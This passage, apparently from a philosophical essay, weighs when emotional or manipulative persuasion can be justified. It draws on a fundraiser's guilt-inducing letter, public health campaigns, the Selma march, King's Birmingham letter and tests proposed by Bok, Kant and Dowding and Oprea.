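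Leaving facts out is worse than making readers feel guilty in one respect, because readers can't notice the omission. A reader who feels terrible can put the letter aside until morning and ask herself whether she deserves to feel that way, but nothing prompts her to think about administration costs she has never heard of. Even so, waiting helps only if she then realises that the guilt is undeserved, and the fundraiser ordered the facts to make that difficult.

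### Persuasion that looks like information

People are less wary when they read a health leaflet than when they read a charity appeal. Brown (2025) argues in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* that health agencies often take advantage of this. They publish what looks like a balanced summary of the evidence, but they have selected and presented the facts to change people's behaviour.

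One of her examples is a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by 25 per cent and carries a 0.1 per cent risk of liver injury. The 25 per cent is relative to the risk without the drug, while the 0.1 per cent is a share of all the patients who take it. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 patients would have a heart attack without the drug and 3 would have one with it. For every 1,000 patients who take it, the drug then prevents one heart attack and causes one liver injury. Both percentages are true, yet most people who read them would think the benefit was far bigger than the risk.

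Agencies that recommend cancer screening sometimes report how many people die of the disease. This number is large and frightening, but it doesn't measure how much screening would reduce a woman's own chance of dying. Brown says screening often reduces that chance very little, if at all.

Brown's objection is based on the fact that listeners assume a speaker will tell them whatever is relevant, and draw conclusions from what she leaves out. In a case that Brown takes from an earlier draft of McKenna's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* (2025), a doctor talks at length to his patient Craig about the virtues of assistive technologies but says very little about their downsides. Craig will conclude that the downsides hardly matter. The doctor relies on Craig's trust but doesn't do what Craig trusts him to do. Brown argues that communication would break down if enough people behaved like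 this.

By this standard, an openly emotional campaign can be better than a neutral-looking leaflet. Brown points out that nobody mistakes campaigns to shame drink-drivers for a balanced account of the evidence, though she doesn't say the campaigns are acceptable. The fundraiser's manipulative letter is somewhere in between. Readers can see that it is asking for money, so they won't expect it to cover both sides. But they may well assume that the fundraiser thinks they deserve to feel guilty, just as they would assume that a friend who scolded them was really angry.

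Some people already read health leaflets as sceptically as they listen to used-car salesmen, and Brown accepts that misleading them is less serious. But leaflets also reach people who expect honesty, and she thinks misleading them is worse than being honest with people who expect a sales pitch. She leaves open whether persuasion might be justified in an emergency, especially when other people are in danger. That exception might cover the fundraiser, who is trying to save other people's children, but it would rarely cover an agency that only wants people to look after their own health.

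### A method that works for any conclusion

Anna, the fundraiser and the health agencies all assume that they are right. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that this assumption is a reason to care about methods. The journalist Tim Harford had suggested using compelling stories and documentaries to interest people in facts. Alexander replied that a health institute can make a moving film about a smoker with lung cancer, but a tobacco company can make an equally moving one about a man who got cancer from asbestos and was saved by tobacco-funded research.

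He calls such methods "symmetric weapons" because they work equally well for either side. Logical debate is "asymmetric" because it favours the side that is right, at least when people are fair-minded and careful. Anyone who relies on symmetric weapons can only "win by coincidence", by happening to have the better film-makers.

To see what difference this makes, suppose that 100 campaigners each try to convince a town of something, and half of them are right. Honest argument works for 70 per cent of those who are right and 40 per cent of those who are wrong. Emotional pressure works for 80 per cent of both. (All these figures are invented.)

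| Method | Right and successful | Wrong and successful | Share of successful campaigners who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest argument | 35 | 20 | 64% |
| Emotional pressure | 40 | 40 | 50% |

Pressure spreads more truths than argument does here, so a campaigner who somehow knew she was right would do better to use it. But it also spreads twice as many falsehoods as argument does, and the 50 campaigners who are wrong may feel just as sure that they are right.

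Honest argument also gives the campaigners a way to find out that they are wrong. Of the 45 whose arguments fail, 30 are wrong, so a campaigner who fails has good reason to reconsider. Pressure fails for ten campaigners who are right and ten who are wrong, so those who fail learn nothing about whether they are right. The fundraiser might not learn much from the total her plain version raised, but readers who are thinking about the drug may write to ask why it costs so much or whether the health service there already supplies it. Readers who just want to stop feeling guilty are more likely to send £20 and throw the letter away.

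The advantage of honest argument depends on the conditions, as Alexander later acknowledged. Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* gives the example of raising the salaries of members of Congress and other senior officials to $1 million. He thinks this would cost only $2 per person in extra taxes and easily pay for itself by attracting slightly better people. But he expects he would lose a Twitter debate about it, because "elitist shill" is much quicker to say than his explanation. He also describes changing his mind about the minimum wage at 20 and again at 25, and being hopelessly confused by 30. So the better-supported side can lose for years, particularly if the strongest arguments are hard to follow. This weakens the case for relying on argument, but it doesn't help the case for pressure, which has no tendency to favour the truth.

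### When emotion helps people see a fact

Alexander's argument goes too far if it treats all emotional appeals as symmetric. McKenna describes a video that shows the horrors of factory farming with very little narration. It contains no explicit argument, but a viewer who decides that factory farming is wrong after watching it may be responding to real moral reasons as rationally as someone who read them in an essay. The facts also gave the film-makers an advantage, because they could film real suffering. A farming company could reply with a film of contented pigs in a clean barn only if it found such pigs or faked the footage.

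An emotion that fits the facts can therefore favour true beliefs over false ones, much as evidence does. This supports the fundraiser's plain letter but not the extra guilt in her other one, which she could provoke just as easily if the drug were useless.

Cases in which people feel too little are harder. A smoker may know the statistics on lung cancer and still not take them seriously. Brown imagines a campaign that shows smokers pictures of diseased lungs and asks them to picture their families watching them struggle to breathe. She accepts that such appeals sometimes give people a more accurate view of their reasons to quit, but she worries that one message reaches many different people. Suppose that a fear of 6 out of 10 is appropriate, and that the pictures add 4 points. A complacent smoker who started at 2 will be about as frightened as he should be, but one who started at 6 will be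 terrified. An agency that prints a million leaflets can't allow for this difference the way a doctor who knows her patient could.

McKenna also defends presenting climate change to conservative audiences as an opportunity for businesses to innovate. Conservatives who expect climate policy to mean the end of capitalism may never properly consider the science, and he thinks this approach removes the obstacle. If the evidence then convinces them, they are being rational. *Science communication, paternalism and spillovers* points out that the same audience might also conclude that climate policy has no economic costs, which could be false. If so, they would have gained a true belief about the climate and a false one about the economy, and it isn't obvious that they would be better informed overall.

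### True beliefs held for bad reasons

Suppose two of the fundraiser's readers, Joan and Peter, both come to believe they should give to the charity. Joan read the plain version and was convinced by the price of the drug and how well it works. Peter read the manipulative letter and thinks he let the girl die. They send the same amount, and at first their different reasons don't seem to matter.

Then a friend points out to Peter that he had never heard of the disease and can't be to blame for the girl's death. The friend is right, and Peter now has no reason to give again. Joan could accept everything the friend said and go on donating. McKenna notes that new evidence is less likely to undermine attitudes people hold for the right reasons.

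Peter will also have trouble applying his belief to other cases. If another charity sends him an equally upsetting letter about a treatment that doesn't work, he has no way of telling that he should treat it differently. Joan will want to know what the treatment costs and whether it cures anyone. If a government starts supplying the drug for free, she will see that her money would do more good elsewhere, while Peter may keep giving as long as he feels guilty.

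Peter's guilt doesn't depend on the evidence, even indirectly. One could object that most beliefs are no different, since few people could prove that the earth goes round the sun, and patients take pills they don't understand. But a patient who trusts a good doctor has a belief that depends indirectly on the evidence, because the doctor would change her advice if the evidence changed. McKenna makes a similar point about employers who automatically enrol their staff in a pension, which staff can reasonably treat as a recommendation if they have grounds to trust the employer. A reader who gave because she had checked that the charity was reliable would be in the same position, even if she knew nothing about the drug.

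The philosopher Stephen John, whom Breakey discusses, argues that scientists may have an ethical reason to hide some of their methods, so that the public goes on believing what is true about the climate. Scientists often do things that look bad to outsiders, such as leaving some data out of an analysis for good reasons. When critics published climate scientists' emails in the "climategate" affair, some people lost confidence in the science because they had an idealised picture of how scientists work.

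But hiding them can strengthen the idealised picture, as John himself observes, and so make people more likely to draw the wrong conclusion next time. Breakey adds that people who discover the concealment will probably resent it and trust the scientists less. He draws on the philosopher David Godden, who says such interference can improve what people believe while making them worse at working things out. Godden would allow it if it eventually enabled people to understand and endorse what someone had done to them. A teacher who simplifies physics for ten-year-olds can meet this condition over several years of lessons. The fundraiser would have to write to Peter again, explain why he should give and admit that Peter had never been to blame.

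## Does it matter that the audience is already manipulated, or refuses to listen?

Several philosophers think working on people's emotions is easier to defend when the audience has spent years under somebody else's influence, or won't listen to the people who most need a hearing. Most objections to the fundraiser's letter assume that her readers would think clearly about the children if she left them alone.

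### An advert about impotence

California's Department of Health Services paid for an advert in which a glamorous young man at a black-tie party lights a cigarette as a beautiful woman walks towards him. The cigarette wilts. She looks horrified, then resigned, and walks away. The same thing happens to three more men, and a voice says that medical researchers now believe cigarettes are a leading cause of impotence.

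Wilkinson, in *Can Manipulative Health Campaigns Be Justified?*, finds the anti-smoking advert about impotence funny but can see why people would call it manipulative. It plays on a widespread male fear, and the men in it are remarkably young. It also blurs the difference between smoking being a leading cause of impotence and impotence being a likely result of smoking. If impotence is rare among young men, smoking could cause half of all cases and still leave nearly all young smokers unaffected.

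The tobacco companies, however, had spent years presenting smoking as manly and sexy. Wilkinson thinks this matters because autonomy includes independence, meaning freedom from other people's control, and the smokers have already lost some of it. He compares the advert with a campaign that uses maternal guilt and selective evidence to get women to attend breast cancer screening. As far as he knows, nobody is successfully manipulating women into avoiding screening, so that campaign would reduce their independence.

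Wilkinson argues that the advert might even free smokers from manipulation. A smoker who has seen only the tobacco companies' version may realise that there is another side and start thinking for himself. He may also decide that everybody is lying, become wary, or stop paying attention to the messages. In each case, nobody is manipulating him any more. But a smoker who believes nobody may ignore his doctor too, so he could gain independence and still be no better at judging the risk.

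The harder case is the one in which the advert simply works, and the smoker gives up because he is certain that he would otherwise become impotent. Wilkinson offers this argument for thinking that the advert could still be justified:

1. Without the advert, tobacco companies manipulate the smoker, and he goes on smoking.
2. With the advert, the health department manipulates him just as much, and he stops.
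3. So he is equally lacking in independence either way, but the advert makes him healthier.
4. Health is valuable, so the result with the advert is better.

Wilkinson calls this argument powerful but a little too quick. It would be better, at least for smokers' autonomy, if the department could free them from manipulation altogether, perhaps with an advert that explained how tobacco companies make smoking look manly. The gain in health must also be worth what people give up for it, since they reasonably care about pleasure and money too. And the department's method must be no worse than the tobacco companies'. Wilkinson thinks lying about health effects is worse than selling cigarettes with a wordless cowboy advert, so the department couldn't use invented statistics to counter one.

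Wilkinson also points out that, without the advert, smokers might eventually have learned from their mistakes. The advert could speed this up by making them ask questions, slow it down by confusing them further, or make no difference. He doubts anyone knows which. He still thinks it likely that some campaigns would improve people's health without increasing how much they are manipulated, but nobody could be very sure that a particular campaign was one of them.

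The claim that nothing is lost also depends on who sees the advert. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 male smokers see it, 120 of whom smoke because of tobacco advertising and 80 for other reasons. If the advert gets 30 of the 120 to quit, Wilkinson's argument works for those 30, who have exchanged one influence for another. The other 90 may now worry about impotence while still thinking that smoking is manly, so two organisations are influencing them instead of one. The 80 who smoke for other reasons were never under the companies' control. A health department buying airtime can't find out why each viewer smokes, as a doctor could with a single patient.

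A final objection is that two wrongs don't make a right. Wilkinson replies that this depends on why manipulation is wrong. If it is wrong because it is bad for people, a campaign that meets his conditions does nothing wrong, since it leaves them better off. But manipulation may be wrong because it fails to respect people, and the department may fail to respect a smoker even if a tobacco company did so first. A man whose boss bullies him into working late could still complain if his wife bullied him into coming home. Wilkinson finds this objection somewhat persuasive, but he suggests that better health might outweigh the wrong if the campaign leaves people no less autonomous. He adds that health agencies should consider whether to risk losing the public's trust.

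The fundraiser can't make much use of this defence. Her readers see plenty of adverts for takeaway food, but nobody is trying to convince them that the disease doesn't matter, so her letter is more like the screening campaign. Even if a newspaper had frightened them for years with exaggerated stories about charity fraud, publishing the charity's audited accounts might correct that fear, but making them feel guilty about the girl wouldn't.

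### Du Bois and Locke on propaganda

Sometimes one side has influenced an audience for so long that the other side can hardly present its case. In *Criteria of Negro Art*, an address to a civil rights conference in Chicago, Du Bois (1926) described a young Black writer who submitted a story about Black characters to a magazine, which rejected it. He changed the characters' colour and the setting and resubmitted it under an assumed name. The magazine accepted it, and the editor promised to take anything else he sent that was good enough. If the story is accurate, the characters' colour mattered more to the editor than the quality of the writing.

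Du Bois, a sociologist who edited the magazine of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, said that "all Art is propaganda and ever must be". He did not object to propaganda by people who thought white blood holy, but he did object when they denied the same right to those who thought Black people human and lovable, which left that side "stripped and silent".

Du Bois's argument resembles Wilkinson's point about tobacco, because American publishers were already giving readers stories that portrayed Black people as clowns and devoted servants. But Du Bois wasn't asking to mislead anyone. He said artists use truth to make themselves understood and goodness to win sympathy, and he complained that white readers would pay only for work that distorted the truth about other races. What he called propaganda could consist entirely of accurate stories that gave readers feelings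 they should already have had.

The philosopher Alain Locke disagreed with him about propaganda. In *Art or Propaganda?*, Locke (1928) worried mainly about its effect on the people who produce it. He thought propaganda "perpetuates the position of group inferiority even in crying out against it", because its producers are always haranguing, threatening or pleading with a more powerful majority. He wanted Black artists to express themselves with confidence instead. He admitted that propaganda had encouraged serious discussion of a social problem, but he also thought it was one-sided, so he proposed a journal open to every point of view. The magazine that published his essay closed after its second issue, which suggests such a journal was hard to keep going.

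The two men may have disagreed less than this suggests. Bunk's *A Right to Paint Us Whole*, a book excerpt, argues that both wanted to free Black artists from pressure by Black readers who demanded respectable characters and white readers who paid for stereotypes. Locke's worry also applies to charities. A letter can be accurate and raise a lot of money but still present a girl's family as helpless people who exist to be pitied. The fundraiser could ask the family what they think of the letter before she posts it.

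### Civic rhetoric

In *Propaganda in Liberal Democracy*, Jason Stanley develops Du Bois's idea into a defence of what he calls civic rhetoric. Following Rawls, he thinks citizens should propose only laws that they could justify to everyone bound by them. This standard, which he calls reasonableness, fails if most citizens don't consider some group's point of view. The group can't easily fix this with arguments, because whatever makes other people ignore its interests also makes them ignore its arguments. Discussion within the majority is unlikely to reveal what it has missed. Stanley concludes that appeals to empathy are often necessary to get others to consider such a group's point of view.

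American prisoners are his main present-day example. When he wrote in 2015, most states barred them from voting, but many counted them as residents of the district where the prison stood. Without their prisoners, eight state legislative districts in Pennsylvania would have had too few residents to qualify as districts. Local voters therefore gained political power from having prisoners nearby, which gave them a reason to favour harsh sentences, while the prisoners could not vote against such sentences.

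To show how civic rhetoric works, Stanley quotes Du Bois's claim in *The Souls of Black Folk* (1903) that few people ever worshipped freedom with as much faith as Black Americans did during slavery. White readers who prized freedom, but thought it was for white people, would recognise their own feeling in people they had excluded. The passage is moving, but it also contains an argument that a reader who felt nothing could still follow. If freedom matters because people cherish it so deeply, it matters for everyone who cherishes it.

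Stanley condemned Bernanke's "fiscal cliff" despite its good purpose, so he needs to explain why civic rhetoric is different. He argues that civic rhetoric makes later debate more reasonable, whereas demagoguery makes it less so. As an example of damage to debate, he describes how academics in the mid-1990s popularised the term "super-predator" for young criminals who supposedly killed without a second thought. One of those academics, James A. Fox, has acknowledged deliberately using strong language to sound an alarm. More than forty states then passed harsh laws on violent crime by children. According to Stanley, people associated the word so closely with Black children that even sober contributions to the debate aroused fear of them.

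Fox may have meant well, but on Stanley's account the word made people less willing to consider how Black children saw things, while Du Bois was trying to make people more willing. Judging rhetoric by its effect on later debate is difficult, though, because speakers may not be able to predict that effect. Stanley himself cites Sarah Sobieraj, who argues that activists' propaganda tends to "sabotage discourse" in ways that hinder the changes they want.

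### The march from Selma

Stanley's best-known example comes from the campaign for voting rights in Selma, Alabama. In early 1965, about 15,000 Black people in the city and the surrounding county were eligible to vote, but fewer than 350 had managed to register. Martin Luther King reports in Chapter 26 of his autobiography that during one month of attempts to register, 57 people got into the registrar's office and 280 went to jail.

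On 7 March, state troopers and the sheriff's men attacked a peaceful march with clubs and tear gas. The attack put 56 marchers in hospital, 18 of them overnight, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Selma to Montgomery March*. That evening, as The Henry Ford's *The Long March to Voting Rights* describes, news of the attack interrupted the television premiere of *Judgment at Nuremberg*, a film about the trial of Nazi judges. President Johnson had told King in December that he couldn't get a voting rights bill through Congress that session. About three months later, he called for one on television.

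Stanley calls the march a model example of democratically acceptable propaganda. He says that King insisted on nonviolence "knowing full well" that the marchers would meet extreme violence, and that he manipulated white Southerners into revealing their hatred to the whole country.

King's account supports only part of this. He says that in successful campaigns like Selma, nonviolent demonstrators went into the streets to exercise their rights, racists attacked them, decent Americans demanded that the government intervene, and the government acted. In February he sent instructions from jail for his colleagues to march to the courthouse again, to let Sheriff Jim Clark "show true colors". But King also says that nobody anticipated the brutality of 7 March. He says he and most of his colleagues expected arrests, because even conservative newspapers had criticised the troopers for their violence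 two weeks earlier. He stayed in Atlanta because an arrest would have made him miss an evening church service, and he felt agonies of conscience afterwards. He had an obvious reason to say this later, but if it is true, he expected his opponents to behave badly but did not foresee how badly.

It isn't clear that King manipulated anybody. The television viewers saw armed men beating people who wanted to vote, and horror was a fitting response. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, a philosophical paper critical of Stanley, points out that it is rational to feel empathy for people who meet brutal violence. King's strategy relied on the troopers' bad behaviour, but they could have let the marchers pass. He was like a Black customer who asks for a table to find out whether the restaurant will refuse him. The paper also raises a worry about the marchers. If King knew that violence was coming, he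 may have been to blame for leading them into it, unless they also knew and chose to go.

King didn't hide the strategy either. In *Let Justice Roll Down*, an essay for *The Nation*, King (1965) explained that the federal government reacts faster when a conflict urgently needs its intervention, and that millions of onlookers learn from demonstrations that inhumanity "wears an official badge". Somebody who read this could still find the pictures from Selma shocking. But readers who learned how the fundraiser had planned her letter would probably feel less guilty.

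Unlike the fundraiser's letter, the strategy also depended on the facts, because cameras could only film brutality that actually happened. American Heritage describes how it failed in Albany, Georgia, where the authorities treated King's marchers with perfect politeness, and succeeded in Birmingham, Alabama, where the police commissioner used dogs and firehoses on them. This makes the method hard to use against people who are behaving decently, but it can also fail against people who behave decently only for the cameras, as it did in Albany, where Black residents were living under segregation too.

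### Shaming people into acting

Many of the people King needed to persuade already agreed with him. *Martin Luther King Jr. on Democratic Propaganda, Shame, and Moral Transformation* (Krishnamurthy, 2022) discusses the letter King wrote from a Birmingham jail in 1963, in reply to eight white clergymen who had urged Black residents to stop demonstrating and wait for the courts. He also aimed it at other "white moderates", including newspaper editors and members of the Kennedy administration. They said that segregation was wrong but did nothing about it, so more proof that it was wrong wouldn't have changed much.

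Krishnamurthy calls the letter "democratic propaganda", meaning truthful propaganda that stirs people's emotions to get them to take democratic action. The main emotion here was shame. In the Prindle Institute interview *Meena Krishnamurthy and Political Emotions*, she explains that King thought white moderates had divided minds. They said they believed in equality but kept finding excuses for delay, partly because they benefited from being white. He wanted to make them feel the contradiction so strongly that they would finally act on their principles.

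This is almost the reverse of the pressure Noggle describes, which gets people to act against their own judgement. If King was right about the moderates, they were already doing that, and he used shame to get them to stop. Some of them may have sincerely believed that the courts would end segregation sooner than marches would. Shame alone would have been unfair to them, because it would have pressured them without answering their argument. But as Krishnamurthy acknowledges, the letter is also a rational argument for civil disobedience, so King did answer them.

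It is hard to tell how well the shaming worked. In the Prindle Institute interview, Krishnamurthy notes that President Kennedy later spoke of shame himself, which some people see as King's influence and others as political strategy. Boycotts were also putting economic pressure on white Americans at the time. The activist Stokely Carmichael thought appealing to shame was a waste of effort because white America had no conscience. King may also have had other readers in mind. Queen's University's *Meena Krishnamurthy's new book, The Emotions of Nonviolence* describes her more recent view that the letter is perhaps primarily about how to motivate oppressed people to join nonviolent protest.

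Shame can also get people to answer an argument they would rather ignore. *Shaming Into Argumentation* (Manolescu, 2006) examines a 1917 address to Congress by the American suffrage leader Carrie Chapman Catt. The alcohol industry feared that women would vote for prohibition and was lobbying against suffrage behind the scenes, so a congressman could oppose votes for women without defending his position in public. Catt asked such men what they would say when their wives and daughters wanted to know why they hadn't seen the change coming, and had left American women to beg for what women in other countries already had.

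She first read the address to a convention of suffragists, who then handed a printed copy to every member of Congress. After that, no congressman could plausibly claim he hadn't been warned. But he could avoid the shame of ignoring her by explaining why he thought she was wrong, so her method left room for disagreement. Manolescu adds that an overwhelmingly intense appeal can end a discussion, because it gives people a reason not to take the speaker seriously. Unlike a congressman who answered her, a reader who answered the fundraiser's letter with a good argument might feel no less guilty about the girl.

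### When a subordinate manipulates

Greenspan thinks the main problem with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms between people, and she compares it to price-fixing. She says this complaint is weaker if the terms were already unfair. Her examples include women who can't pursue their ends openly, and employees whose boss would reject a proposal if he knew it was theirs. She calls manipulation that makes up for existing unfairness "compensatory".

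Suppose an assistant's boss dismisses every idea she suggests, so she drops hints until he thinks of one himself. He could hardly complain that she misled him about whose idea it was, because she would have told him if he had been willing to listen. But if she frightened him with a false rumour that he was about to lose his job, he would have a serious complaint, since she didn't need to do that to get her idea a fair hearing. And if she manipulated a receptionist who had always treated her well, the boss's unfairness would not excuse it. Greenspan leaves open how far powerlessness can justify manipulation, but her account suggests that it matters who made the terms unfair and how far the manipulator goes to correct them.

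The fundraiser might say that she is only speaking for powerless children. The children can't write to ten thousand households, but she can, and her readers are not refusing to listen, since she expects her plain letter to raise £40,000. Greenspan also discusses a charity advert like "You can help this child, or you can turn the page." She thinks people who are morally cornered in this way can legitimately complain of unfairness, even if whoever cornered them had a worthy aim. She doesn't claim that cornering people is never justified.

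### Does every movement think itself unheard?

*The Defectiveness of Propaganda* rejects the idea that propaganda can be good. It defines propaganda as a message that is meant to persuade a large group of people for political ends and that its makers know, or should know, is false, misleading or otherwise defective. An appeal to an emotion that the facts don't warrant counts as defective. The paper therefore classifies the Selma march as legitimate protest, and says Stanley has given no good reason to call *The Souls of Black Folk* propaganda.

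Much of this disagreement is about a word, since both sides approve of the march. But the paper also doubts that good propaganda is the best answer to bad propaganda, since American women plausibly won important rights in the 1970s mainly through legal and political efforts, including arguments before the Supreme Court. This is weak evidence about groups that nobody listens to, because women by then could vote and had lawyers to argue their cases. Most of the women Catt spoke for could not vote, and neither could most Black residents of Selma.

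The paper makes a stronger point about the songs protesters sang outside the Wisconsin capitol in 2011 against the governor's budget bill. It says the merit of a message can't depend on whether we sympathise with the cause. If it did, each side would approve of its own exaggerations and condemn the other's. The same goes for claims to be unheard, which almost any movement can make. *The Story of Selma* (1965), a Selma and Dallas County Chamber of Commerce pamphlet that described a thriving city, was subtitled "The Other Side of The Coin". Selma's white business owners evidently felt that the country had been listening only to their critics, and they may have been right about the news coverage that spring.

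But feeling ignored is different from having no way to make people listen, and outsiders can often tell which is happening by checking who can vote, publish and testify, and who goes to jail for trying. Losing an argument is also different from being denied a hearing. Stanley quotes Senator John McCain, who told fellow Republicans in 2013 that they had fought the new health care law in a "fair and honest manner" and lost because they were in the minority. They had received a hearing, so they couldn't use Stanley's defence of civic rhetoric.

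The difficult cases involve groups that have formal rights but still can't get anyone's attention. Du Bois's young writer was free to send his stories to any magazine. He discovered the problem by changing the characters in a story and sending it back. Campaigners could run a similar test by sending the same letter under different names. If readers accept an argument from one person but reject it from another with equal credentials, they are probably judging the speaker, whereas if they reject it from both, they may just disagree.

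Stanley limits how even a group that really is unheard may persuade people. Suppose campaigners for prisoners find that the public ignores an accurate film about a man in solitary confinement, but responds to a version that falsely implies he is innocent. Stanley objects to misleading people even by implication, because the harm spreads well beyond the particular case. Viewers of the second film might conclude that solitary confinement is terrible for innocent people but acceptable for everyone else, and the public would then go on ignoring most prisoners. An act consequentialist might still defend the film if it ended solitary confinement, but she would have to show that sympathy for an innocent man would help guilty prisoners too.

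## Which tests can a speaker apply before using such a method?

A speaker who accepts that manipulation is sometimes justified still has to decide whether it is justified in her own case. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this. Most depend on whether she could defend the method openly, whether the people she influences would agree to it, or whether the benefits would outweigh the harm.

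### Bok's procedure for lies

The philosopher Sissela Bok set out a procedure in *Lying*, her 1978 book, for people who are tempted to deceive someone. It has three steps:

1. Look for an honest way to get the same result, and use it if there is one.
2. Set out the moral reasons for and against the lie, including the reasons that the people deceived would give.
3. Ask whether a public of reasonable people would accept the defence.

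In *Test to Determine Whether One Should Lie*, Lee quotes a version of the test for counsellors, under which they should lie to a client only as a last resort.

Bok wants other people involved because liars are poor judges of their own excuses. A review of her book in The New York Review of Books quotes her warning about people who think their enemies have no right to the truth. Such people see no reason to look for alternatives to lying, and their low opinion of those they deceive seems to justify the lies.

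One of her examples is Lyndon Johnson's 1964 presidential campaign. Johnson presented himself as the candidate of peace while his officials were planning to escalate the war in Vietnam, and the bombing campaign began early the next year. His side could argue that candour might lose votes, that opponents might distort what he said, that there was no time to educate the public, and that the plans were not final. But he could honestly have said that he hadn't ruled out escalation. The public that had to accept his defence would include the voters he misled, and it is hard to imagine many of them doing so.

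Bok's reasons for caution cover more than lies, so the procedure may still apply to the fundraiser, even though every sentence in her letter is true. *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* observes that some moralists have condemned all lying, but none has condemned all deception. Yet Lee, in *Bok*, quotes Bok as comparing deceit with violence because both can coerce people into acting against their will. A misleading arrangement of true facts can do this as well as a false statement can.

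Her first step is harder to pass when the method is emotional manipulation than when it is lying. Someone hiding a friend from a murderer may have nothing to say that is both true and safe, but the fundraiser can always present the same facts with less pressure, though this may raise less money.

Her third step is harder to apply to the letter than to a politician's lie about a war, where the public can compare what he said with what he knew. To judge the letter, people would have to agree on how guilty its readers should feel, and reasonable people disagree about that. The fundraiser can partly avoid this problem by telling the people judging her letter how guilty she thinks readers should feel and how guilty she is trying to make them.

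The counsellors' version gives the wrong answer when the public is prejudiced. Its users ask how society would react if it knew about the lie, and many white residents of Selma in 1965 would have accepted a lie that kept their Black neighbours from voting. Bok avoids this by specifying reasonable people, but speakers usually have to imagine those people, and they tend to imagine people who agree with them. The fundraiser would learn more by showing both letters to a few real people who don't care about her charity.

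### The publicity principle

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for "nudges", which are small changes to how choices are presented, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. Under their publicity principle, a government may not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens.

The idea goes back to Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), he held that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle a person acts on. Kant meant this test only as a way to identify wrongs, so an action that passes it could still be wrong for another reason.

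The publicity test seems to rule out some acts that aren't wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, if the police announced the date of a raid on the local mafia, the mafiosi would hide and the raid would fail, but that doesn't make it unjust. The test can avoid this problem by requiring the police to publish their general policy instead of the particular plan. They can admit that they sometimes raid buildings without warning, and the raids still work. This change doesn't help the fundraiser much, because readers who knew her general policy would discount all her letters.

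The publicity test can also pass principles that are clearly wrong. Kant thought a ruler could announce that he would put rebels to death, because the announcement would not weaken someone so powerful. According to the encyclopedia, this means that the stronger a despot is, the more of his principles can pass the test.

Wilkinson made a related objection to Thaler and Sunstein in 2013, that some governments seem comfortable defending extremely manipulative policies. A minister who controls the newspapers can defend almost anything without hearing a reply. One could say that he is willing but not really able to defend his policy, because his defence is bad. But then we need a way to tell good defences from bad ones, which the publicity principle doesn't supply.

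### The hypothetical disclosure test

Dowding and Oprea, who proposed the two conditions for honest persuasion, have a more precise test. The speaker drafts a statement that would tell people everything relevant about why she chose her method. She then considers how embarrassed she would be to hand it over and whether its readers would feel manipulated.

A cafeteria manager could put up a sign saying that the fruit is at eye level because people tend to pick what they see first and he wants them to eat well. A supermarket manager would be less happy to explain that the products at eye level are there because their makers paid the most. The fundraiser would probably be very embarrassed to write that she doesn't think her readers have much to feel guilty about, but wanted them to feel guilty anyway because guilty people give more.

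But embarrassment depends partly on temperament. A hardened political consultant might read out his most cynical memo without shame, while a shy doctor might blush to admit that she smiled at a nervous patient on purpose. The readers' reaction partly corrects for this, but it has its own bias. Dowding and Oprea expect people to feel manipulated when they disagree with the speaker's reasons but not when they agree. A supporter of the charity might forgive the letter because she is glad about the money, so her reaction would partly reflect how much she likes the cause.

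The test also measures how manipulative a method is, not whether it is justified. Tonya the terrorist would be furious to learn how Irving got her to reveal where the bomb was. That shows he manipulated her thoroughly, but he may still have been justified.

### Consent beforehand

If people have agreed to let someone manipulate them, the manipulation is arguably part of their own plan. Dowding and Oprea discuss someone who gives a personal trainer permission to nudge him into exercising more. He doesn't have to approve each trick in advance. The fundraiser could also add a box to her donation form for people who want letters that push them to give. Some would tick it because they mean to give every year and never get round to it. They would have little reason to complain, but most of the ten thousand households have never had the chance to agree or refuse.

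Bok applied this idea to politics. She thought that deceiving people for their own sake made no sense in a democracy without their "genuine consent to deceit". A government can't ask every citizen about every poster, so the consent would have to be collective. Nys and Engelen, in *Judging Nudging* (2017), argue that even nudges that violate some people's autonomy can be the legitimate outcome of a genuinely democratic process. Dowding and Oprea add that voters in some countries value welfare more and autonomy less than voters in others, so the same mildly manipulative policy might be acceptable in Sweden and unacceptable in the United States.

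Collective consent leaves out the people who lose the vote. If 60 per cent of a country approves of frightening health campaigns, the other 40 per cent will still see the posters. They may have to accept the result, as they accept a tax they voted against, but it would be odd to say they consented to being frightened.

Requiring consent also seems too strict in emergencies. The frightened neighbour knows where the bomb is, and Irving has no time to ask her whether he may make her feel guilty.

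### Endorsement afterwards

A speaker who can't get consent beforehand can try to predict whether people will endorse the result later, as Blumenthal-Barby did when she defended frightening pictures on cigarette packets.

However, successful manipulation can itself produce the endorsement. Peter, the reader who came to believe that he had let the girl die, might thank the fundraiser for what he thinks she taught him, and he would be more grateful the more completely she misled him. The other Tonya had decided to leave an abusive partner before Irving manipulated her into staying away. She is in a better position to approve, because her gratitude to him agrees with a judgement she had reached without him.

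A speaker can test whether people still approve of the method once they know how it influenced them. In a hypothetical example, a fundraiser sends a manipulative letter to 200 households, and 24 of them donate. Eighteen of the donors say they are glad they got the letter. She then tells them that she meant to make them feel guiltier than she thought they should, and only nine are still glad. Half of those who first approved did so only because they didn't know what she had done. She should also ask the 176 households that gave nothing, because some of them will have felt bad without the satisfaction of helping anyone.

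Even informed people can be wrong about whether they have a legitimate complaint. A congressman whom Carrie Chapman Catt shamed into defending his opposition to women's suffrage might have resented it for the rest of his life. That wouldn't show that she had treated him unfairly, because she had only asked him to answer an argument.

### Necessity and proportion

A manipulative method is necessary if no honest method would achieve the same aim. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between pro tanto and prima facie wrongs, a speaker doesn't need to look for an honest method if the presumption against manipulation fails, as it does for a playwright.

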